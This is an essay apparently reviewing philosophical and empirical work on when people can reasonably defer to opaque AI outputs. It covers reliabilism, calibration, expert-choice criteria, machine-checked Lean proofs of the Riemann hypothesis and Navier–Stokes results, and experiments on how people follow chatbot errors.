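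Machine learning systems fail in the same way, and their limits are harder to find because nobody wrote them down. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. Its makers trained it on galaxies from one simulation program. When they tried it on galaxies from another, it could not make the estimate, and because the network is opaque, it is hard to tell which difference between the programs was responsible.

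A model's alarms can become less reliable even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a system catches 95% of melanomas and correctly clears 95% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where 20% of moles are melanomas, checking 10,000 moles produces 1,900 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so an alarm is right 83% of the time. In a general screening programme where 1% are melanomas, checking the same number produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so an alarm is right 16% of the time.

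A good track record may also fail to carry over from one place to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States according to Durán, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Durán calls the system "locally" reliable. This disagreement doesn't show that Watson was wrong, though, and hospitals would need data on patients' outcomes to judge that.

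Some models return a probability with each answer, which could warn users of such trouble. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts, so that about 30% of the scans it rates at 30% do show disease. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers can achieve calibration in the laboratory but that it is hard to maintain when the data change. The probabilities are therefore least dependable on changed data, which is when users most need the warning.

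Durán proposes that people suspend their trust in a system when conditions change. If travellers start to wear surgical masks, border officials should stop relying on a face-recognition system that was accurate on bare faces. They can start again when the masks come off, or when developers have adapted the system. This is reasonable, but it requires someone to notice the change and know that it matters. A change in how a hospital codes its diagnoses, for example, is harder to notice than people wearing masks.

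### Rare errors that matter

Humphreys criticizes reliabilism, arguing that one outrageous mistake can end trust in a system even if it hardly changes the error rate. For example, a face-recognition system that has always found the right suspect could lose our trust by placing an innocent person at a murder scene.

Durán replies that some errors are bad luck. He suggests running the system again under similar conditions and treating the fault as systematic if the same error returns. That works for a passing hardware fault, but many trained models always give the same output for the same input, so nearly all their mistakes would return and few would count as bad luck. His more useful suggestion is to ask which piece of evidence was inadequate, incorrect or missing when people judged the system reliable, and what better evidence would have exposed the problem.

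A good record is also weak evidence about rare events. Suppose serious errors occur independently at a rate p. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a serious error, a rate of 3 in 1,000 is still hard to rule out. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a serious error. Few hospitals or courts will ever see that many, so they need some other reason to trust a system when a single error can be catastrophic.

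### Evidence that connects the model to the world

One such reason is knowing why the model's inputs should be related to what it predicts. Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The model showed how mild preferences could divide a city, but nobody knew whether they divide real cities until researchers collected evidence about people's preferences years later.

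She then compares three equally opaque neural networks. The link is strong for the melanoma network, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. It is weaker for Deep Patient, which predicts dozens of conditions from medical records. Deep Patient predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, not only disease.

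The link between a model's accuracy and the explanation drawn from it is weakest for a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb shape both faces and orientation. Sullivan points out that the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have no connection with those hormones.

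Sullivan asks whether scientists can understand something through a model, not whether they should believe its outputs. The dating-site network may predict well on dating sites without providing that understanding. Her idea matters for deference because evidence of a link between a model and the phenomenon helps people judge where else the model will predict well. A network that relies on grooming will probably do worse on passport photographs, while one that relies on the features of a melanoma should work at another clinic with similar patients and cameras.

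Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan doubts the wrong thing. Machine learning models, unlike Schelling's coins, are built from real data, so they already have a link to the world, but the mechanism behind the patterns they find is missing. This seems a fair correction, since Deep Patient did learn something true about its records. The practical problem remains, though, because people who don't know the mechanism also don't know what would break the pattern.

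Direct checking can make up for not knowing the mechanism behind a prediction. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a search for asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work proposed 2,487 new ones. Astronomers know what asteroid trails look like, so the link between the network's proposals and real trails was strong. Scientists still examined the proposals and confirmed 1,701, leaving nearly a third unconfirmed. Because they could check the proposals themselves, they did not have to defer to the network.

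### What the user has to be able to say

Under Premise 1, a person is justified if the algorithm is reliable, even if they have no idea that it is. This is little help to someone deciding whether to trust the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that a theory meant to guide action must require reasons that the user can give. They note that Durán and Formanek already required people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, and they take this requirement further than Durán and Formanek did.

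Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot that helps police search buildings for radioactive material. It draws a radiation map, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays. With the same robot and map, an officer who knows these limits will be cautious in the right places, and one who doesn't will walk into danger. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is a property of the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how they interpret the output. A laboratory score for the machine alone doesn't measure that interpretation.

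They also argue that the standard should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays can rely on memory if a mistake would cost them a small fine, but should check the opening hours if a mistake would be disastrous. By the same reasoning, 95% accuracy may be enough for sorting holiday photographs but far too low for a radiation map.

Few users can test a robot themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, as validation teams do for the models that banks use. Developers would have to describe to the certifiers their main design choices, the problems they expect, and what they have done about those problems. Users could then state a reason for their trust, namely that a competent body tested the system for this use and found it good enough. They would still have to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people in liberal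 democracies usually have good grounds to do so, because others are free to criticise certifiers.

The objection succeeds, but it calls for something different from the understanding Hills described. The officer needs to know the map's limits but not the physics of radiation. Likewise, a loan officer can say that her bank's model was right about 95% of similar applicants, which supports the bank's belief that an applicant will default. That record gives the applicant no information about her own finances, and whether the bank owes her more is a separate question.

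Peters defends a weaker requirement. For him, taking responsibility for a system means being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He is responding to Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that science depends on people who can take responsibility for their tools, and that nobody can take full responsibility for a tool that nobody fully understands. Peters replies that parents are liable for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't understand the child's brain. He adds that scientists don't fully know how their own minds reach conclusions, which is why science has replication and other outside checks. The comparison with scientists is persuasive, but the one with children shows less, because a parent's liability gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. It is useful to know who is liable for a system's mistakes, but that isn't evidence that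 its output is correct.

### Choosing between experts, and between machines

People have always had to decide whom to believe about subjects they cannot judge themselves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. It considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five also apply to machines to some degree.

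Arguments are a worse guide to a language model's reliability than to a human expert's. Goldman knew that novices can seldom check an expert's premises, but thought they could sometimes notice that one expert answers objections better than another. A language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection, as the system that justified "sugar cube" line by line did, so a novice can learn very little from its fluency. An argument that cites a document the user can open is better evidence, because the user can check the document instead of relying on how well the model argues.

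A model's certificates and test results correspond to an expert's credentials, but they are narrower. A doctor keeps her licence as she learns, and can often recognise a case that is beyond her. A test result applies to one version of a model on one class of cases, and an update may make it out of date. The financial interests to consider are those of the company selling the model. Many of IBM's claims for Watson turned out to be exaggerated, according to the press reports that Durán cites. An auditor should therefore ask who chose the test and what they stood to gain from a good score.

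Of the ways we judge human experts, track records carry over best to machines, and they are easier to compile for machines than for people. A hospital can test a model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, while few doctors have any tally of their own diagnoses. Goldman explained that novices can use a track record without expertise. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A lender can likewise see whether a borrower defaults. But nobody can see whether a patient received the best possible treatment, because we never observe what the other treatments would have done.

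Agreement is the easiest of the five to misread. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this doesn't always hold. It might fail because some followers would have left if they had discovered that the guru was a fraud, so their staying is some evidence that he isn't one. But their agreement adds less the more blindly they follow him.

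Models trained on similar data tend to share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right 98.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors are also errors of the other, both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so when they agree they are right only 94.4% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they are right 90% of the time when they agree, the same as either model alone. A decision-maker can measure the overlap by comparing the models' errors on cases with known answers.

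Doboszewski and Elder therefore count agreement only between methods whose independence researchers can demonstrate. They are cautious about PRIMO, a method that produced a sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Its developers trained it on simulations that assumed a mass for the black hole, and that mass came partly from an earlier picture. Both pictures were also made from the same 2017 observations, so any resemblance between them only weakly confirms either.

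### When deference is reasonable

It is most reasonable to defer to an output that nobody can explain when four conditions hold. First, feedback is frequent, so people soon find out whether the outputs are right. Second, the environment is stable, so past results are still evidence. Third, the case belongs to a known class on which someone has tested the model. Fourth, errors are reversible, so the rare ones that a good record cannot rule out do limited damage. Real uses vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

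| Use of a model | Feedback | Conditions | Class of cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroid trails | Scientists can check every proposal | One telescope | Images from a single archive | Easy to correct |
| Choosing moles for biopsy | Quick for moles that doctors remove, slow for the rest | Cameras and patients vary | Known, if tests covered every skin tone | A needless biopsy is minor, a missed melanoma can kill |
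| Refusing loans | None on refused applicants | Change with the economy | Mostly known from the application | Some applicants can borrow elsewhere |
| Jailing defendants before trial | None on what they would have done if released | Change with laws and policing | Depends on the local court | Nobody can give back the time |

The conditions partly compensate for one another. An astronomer with good feedback can tolerate a vaguely defined class, because mistakes will show up and do little harm. But when errors are irreversible, good feedback helps only the people whose cases come later.

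Decision-makers can also improve the conditions. A bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, to learn how many repay. A hospital can let the model clear only the moles it rates as very low risk, send the others to a dermatologist, and call back a sample of the cleared patients to see what the model missed. A court's options are less clear. It could release a random sample of the defendants a model rates as dangerous, but if the ratings are any good, some of those released would hurt someone.

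## Proofs that are checked but not understood

A court that jails a defendant because of a risk score cannot tell whether the score was right, because it never learns what he would have done if released. Mathematicians, by contrast, can have a computer check every step of a proof and be practically certain that the theorem is true, even if nobody has followed the argument. Mathematics is therefore useful for studying what people still lack when they know an answer is right but do not understand why.

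### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is software that verifies mechanically that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. The best known is Lean, which is also the language in which people write the proofs. A small part of the software, the kernel, does the checking. People, search programs and language models can all propose steps, and it doesn't matter how they found them, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. In *Lean*, the system's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, tells users that they need to trust only this kernel, not him or his automation.

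In de Moura's example, an odd number is one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k (0, 1, 2 and so on). To prove that 3 is odd, a user has to supply a k that works. The kernel accepts 1 but rejects 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the user squares n = 2k + 1 to get n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, then supplies 2k² + 2k as the whole number that makes n² odd. Longer proofs chain together thousands or millions of steps like these.

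Kernels have had bugs, like other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Agreement between kernels is therefore better evidence that a proof is correct than agreement between similarly trained language models.

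Users also have to check what a proof assumes. A writer can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and fill it in later, or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. Anthropic's paper *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no steps marked "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the Lean proof added certainty to an argument they already had.

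The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone mistakenly defines odd numbers as those of the form k + 1 instead of 2k + 1. Every number from 1 upwards then counts as odd, and the kernel will accept a proof that the number after an odd number is always odd, which is false in the ordinary sense of "odd". The proof is valid under the mistaken definition because if n = k + 1, then n + 1 = (k + 1) + 1, which has the required form.

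The theorem about squares holds even under the wrong definition, so proving it would not reveal the slip. The kernel would also accept a proof that 2 is odd, using k = 1, but only someone who already knows that 2 is even would see that as a warning. A proof checker removes the need to understand the proof, but somebody still has to understand the statement, which is usually far shorter.

### The Riemann hypothesis

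The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Riemann linked the primes to the zeta function, which takes a point on a plane and returns another point. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and a large amount of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), he chose the approach and steered the work to a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. Alpöge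 admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Two organisations certified the result the next day: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. The code is 17 million lines long, according to their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran an inert copy of the proof through several independent checkers, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

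Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files, more code than anyone could read in a working lifetime, and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. In his tests, the checker con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes and another checker accepted it in about 28, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

A mistake in the formal statement of the hypothesis would pass every checker. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves this out when it remarks that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody had shaped it to fit Alpöge's proof. The same project had proved Dirichlet's theorem,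 which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Deriving a known theorem from closely related definitions is evidence that the definitions are right, just as proving that 2 is odd would be evidence of a mistake. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that on 23 November Alpöge apologised for saying that a written version of the proof would be 250,000 pages long, a figure repeated in many news reports, and explained that it was a joke. The Lean code was real, though he admitted that it was "full of garbage" and that much of it might be unnecessary. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that mathematicians know the proof is correct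 but "just don't know what the proof is".

### The Navier–Stokes equations

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how liquids and gases flow. For decades mathematicians tried to find out whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company published a written paper and a Lean version, which its model GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write and verify.

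This case shows why the exact statement matters. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are both among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI proved the two labelled C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result, that a flow can break down without any outside force.

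A headline could describe both results as "Navier–Stokes solved". Someone who knows the equations would see the difference, but someone who knows only that software accepted a proof would have no reason to ask about an outside force.

### Answers and solutions

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think OpenAI's September result was an answer but perhaps not a solution. They distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of deductions that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they know and use to make further progress. A genuine proof is both, and a solution to a problem requires a genuine proof.

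A logical proof and an intelligible argument used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. Now a machine can produce the logical proof without the intelligible argument. De Toffoli and Duede add that an intelligible argument without a complete logical proof is at least as serious a problem. The geometer William Thurston had a deep insight into the shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, but published incomplete proofs. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that this could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", since it was unclear what others could safely use.

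Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a long list of cases. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the result.

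Many leading mathematicians still hold this view. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics. He was praising the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics. In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, granted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks, because a solved problem is only a stand-in for the understanding mathematicians want.

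In an interview that Understanding AI quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between existing kinds. When only people could solve such problems, anyone who solved one had almost certainly understood something new. This is no longer true, since Alpöge solved the most famous of these problems without understanding parts of the solution.

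Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that a proof's formal correctness, meaning that someone could translate it into a formal system, is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. Alpöge's original code illustrates why it is not sufficient. It is plausibly not necessary either, since an argument with a gap can teach people a great deal, as Thurston's did. But readers need some assurance that the gap can be filled, which is why Jaffe and Quinn objected.

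Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. To prove that the square of an odd number is odd, the plan is to write the number as 2k + 1, multiply out, and look for twice something plus one. Someone who sees this can prove at once that the product of any two odd numbers is odd, because (2j + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2jk + j + k) + 1. Someone who only checked that each line followed from the one before might not think of it. A proof of 17 million lines may also have a plan, but a reader would have to find it among the unnecessary code.

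De Toffoli and Duede go too far when they deny that AI "really" solved a problem. Whether an answer is enough depends on why someone asked. The Clay Institute, which set the Navier–Stokes problem, said it wanted a proof because proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding", so an answer alone falls short of what it wanted. But an answer is enough for a mathematician who only needs to know whether flows can break down before starting on something else.

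### What people can do with a checked answer

A checked answer settles a question, and people can build on it straight away. Many theorems in number theory begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved one of these, about a standard formula that estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the formula's error is less than

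√x · ln x / 8π.

For x = 10¹⁰⁰, the formula gives about 4.36 × 10⁹⁷ primes, far too many to count, with an error of less than 10⁵¹, so about the first 46 digits are right. This error bound was conditional for fifty years. The new proof removes the condition, and people can use the bound without understanding the proof.

A mathematician writing in Nautilus (2026) claims that people who don't know why a piece of mathematics works cannot apply it. Schoenfeld's bound is a counterexample, but his own example shows what he means. In the mid-2000s, mathematicians, statisticians and an electrical engineer worked out how MRI scanners could build an image from far fewer measurements. They had to see that the question was worth asking, then combine several areas of mathematics and invent some more. A library of certified theorems would have helped them, but they could not have found the question from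 the theorems alone.

A proof can also come before its explanation. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him with an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge had found the proof in a library that holds every possible book and never claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," added Calegari, who tells his students that understanding is the goal.

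That work has moved quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, published two versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines written for readability and one of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original number. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and found no errors. He has also used several AI systems to draft an account of the ideas in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November the draft ran to 265 pages, though some intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow.

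Simplifying a Lean proof is safer than simplifying an ordinary one, because the kernel can recheck the proof after each change and catch mistakes that might otherwise go unnoticed. Lawrence Paulson, who has spent years translating advanced mathematics into formal proofs, wrote that computers seldom saw further than mathematicians, but that if they ever found truly deep proofs, people would have to insist on intelligible justifications as well (Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*). His first claim is out of date, but AI has made intelligible justifications easier to produce.

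De Toffoli and Duede accept that future systems will probably produce proofs that are both certified and intelligible, so the gap between certificate and written explanation may be temporary. They argue that a machine that solved every problem would still not have finished mathematics, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, teach, and value beauty and depth. This is a good argument against treating mathematics as a game that AI has won. Even if machines can explain their proofs, readers still have to understand the explanations. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said of the Riemann proof that if it satisfies the computer, it will very likely satisfy him too, "but I have to do the work" (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

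### A disproof that people could use

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs, among n points on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, 1,998,000 pairs are a unit apart if the unit is one grid step. If the unit is five steps, about 5.96 million pairs are a unit apart, because two points separated by three steps along and four up are also five steps apart (3² + 4² = 5²).

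Someone who sees why 5 works will look for a number whose square is a sum of two squares in more ways. For instance, 65² equals 16² + 63², 25² + 60², 33² + 56² and 39² + 52², and a unit of 65 steps gives about 16.5 million pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than grids like these. More exactly, he conjectured that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε > 0, some arrangements exceed this bound for arbitrarily large n.

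Mathematicians wrote a readable account of the disproof, and its technique soon helped with a different conjecture. Contrasting the disproof with the Riemann proof, as Alpöge first released it, helps to separate the five jobs of understanding: reaching the right answer, noticing a wrong one, handling new cases, giving reasons and producing further ideas.

A proof certificate establishes that an answer is right as well as any understanding could. Checking it also catches most errors, since a kernel will reject a faulty step that a tired referee would miss. People still have to notice when the theorem proved is not the one they wanted, as with the misdefined odd numbers or the outside force on the fluid.

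A certified theorem covers only the cases within its statement. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised hypothesis about a family of functions, but the certificate has no bearing on functions outside that family. Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of them, based on what he understands of the argument. A reader of the unit distance account can likewise ask which steps depend on distances in the plane and which would work elsewhere.

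With only the certificate, a mathematician has an excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis but cannot explain to a student why the zeros lie on the critical line. "The computer checked it" is much better evidence than the neighbour's "my brother told me", but neither explains why the claim is true.

The reuse of the unit distance technique is the clearest example of a proof leading to a further idea. A certificate for the same theorem would have established that Erdős was wrong without giving anyone an idea of what to try next. A language model might extract a technique from unread code and apply it elsewhere, so new theorems don't strictly require a person who understands the old ones. Someone would still have to decide which of those theorems were worth having. It is not yet clear whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas of this kind. Jonathan Keating of the University of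 Oxford thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was new theory and how much was existing techniques.

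## What people keep when a machine does the reasoning

A mathematician who relies on the certificate for the Riemann hypothesis knows they have not followed the proof, while someone who reads a short, fluent answer from a chatbot may not notice they have missed anything. Recent experiments have tested whether people catch an AI's mistakes, whether they can explain conclusions they reached with its help, and how they manage without it.

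### Catching a wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. Psychologists use puzzles like this to see whether people check an answer that comes easily. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven such puzzles to see whether people check an answer that comes from a chatbot. Its three experiments included 1,372 people, counting a small online repeat of the first.

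In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

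People consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and suggests that about 14 in every 100 answers were wrong with the chatbot but would have been right without it.

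Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The people who gave those 14 answers could have solved the puzzles. This is a problem for the argument that a machine cannot replace understanding, because it assumes that people who understand a subject will notice wrong outputs, and evidently they notice only if they check.

The same figures also give some support to the case for substitution. If the chatbot had been right on a share q of the puzzles, and people had used it in the same way, they would have solved (31.5 + 39.5q)% of them. That is more than the 45.8% they solved alone if q is above 0.36. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved 69%, far more than they did alone but far fewer than the chatbot would have. People would probably consult a better chatbot more often, so the real figure might be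 higher. But on questions that an AI nearly always gets right, people make more mistakes by ignoring it than by trusting it.

Doctors sometimes fail to use good AI advice and sometimes follow bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In smaller studies of medical images, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

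### Confidence, haste and rewards

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Across its right and wrong answers, their accuracy rose only from about 46% to 51%, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened from about 20 points to 26. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

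In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. They were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. More confident people were still somewhat more likely to be correct, but an auditor who asked decision-makers how sure they were would learn little about whether the AI had misled them.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, accuracy fell less when the chatbot was right, from 80.0% to 71.3%. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1% of the puzzles under time pressure.

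In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without rewards or feedback. But they also did much better without the chatbot, solving 64.2% of such puzzles instead of 42.4%. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 45.5% and the other group solved 30.7%. Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with rewards and feedback and by about 12 points in the other group, because the first group was more accurate without the chatbot.

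The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. This matters outside the laboratory because a bank can pay its staff to be careful but gets no feedback on its refusals.

People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. All three experiments used short puzzles designed to mislead, and a chatbot that gave the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a current model would. Each person took part only once, and most had no way to learn how reliable the chatbot was. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond when an unfamiliar AI is wrong than of how often AI misleads them at work.

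### Explaining the conclusion afterwards

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to account for their answers, which Shaw and Nave did not do. In the experiment, each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report that included a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Afterwards everyone had to state the root cause without the assistant, as if the boss had not yet read the reply, and answer two multiple-choice questions.

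The assistant raised the quality of the replies by 1.242 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.834 among people with more. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores vary. On a bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves a person from the middle to a score above 84% of others.

On questions answered without the assistant, less educated people who had been able to use it earlier scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, enough to move someone from the middle to about the 57th percentile. Among more educated people the difference was 0.071, which could be due to chance. So the assistant did no harm on average, but most of its benefit disappeared when people could no longer use it. About 13% of the comparison group seem to have secretly used an AI, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

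Cruces and colleagues then compared people within the assisted group by how much of the task they had asked the AI to help with and how long they had worked. Heavy users who worked for a short time wrote replies as good as those of heavy users who took longer. On the unaided questions, the heavy users who took longer scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who had used little help and little time, while those who worked for a short time scored only 0.065 above them. A boss could not have told from the replies which heavy users could explain them, though requiring written reasons without the AI might have revealed it.

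People chose how long to work, and time is a crude measure of effort, so this comparison doesn't prove that effort made the difference. The pattern held after adjustment for education, age and work experience. People who worked longer with little help from the AI also did well on the unaided questions, which suggests that what they kept came mostly from their own work.

The researchers say that the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning, because the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem. Participants did not have to diagnose a second business. Stating the root cause shows one ability on Hills's list, explaining in your own words why something is so, but people who have just read the AI's diagnosis may only be remembering it.

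### Having a skill and not using it

A person who does badly without an AI may have lost a skill, never learned it, or have it but not use it. Someone who lost the skill needs retraining, someone who never learned it needs teaching, and someone who doesn't use it needs a reason to make the effort. Test scores alone often don't distinguish these cases.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 American adults fifteen fraction problems, starting with ones as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and moving on to ones with three steps. One group could use GPT-5 on the first twelve problems. It had been given the solutions in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had had access to it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who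 had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

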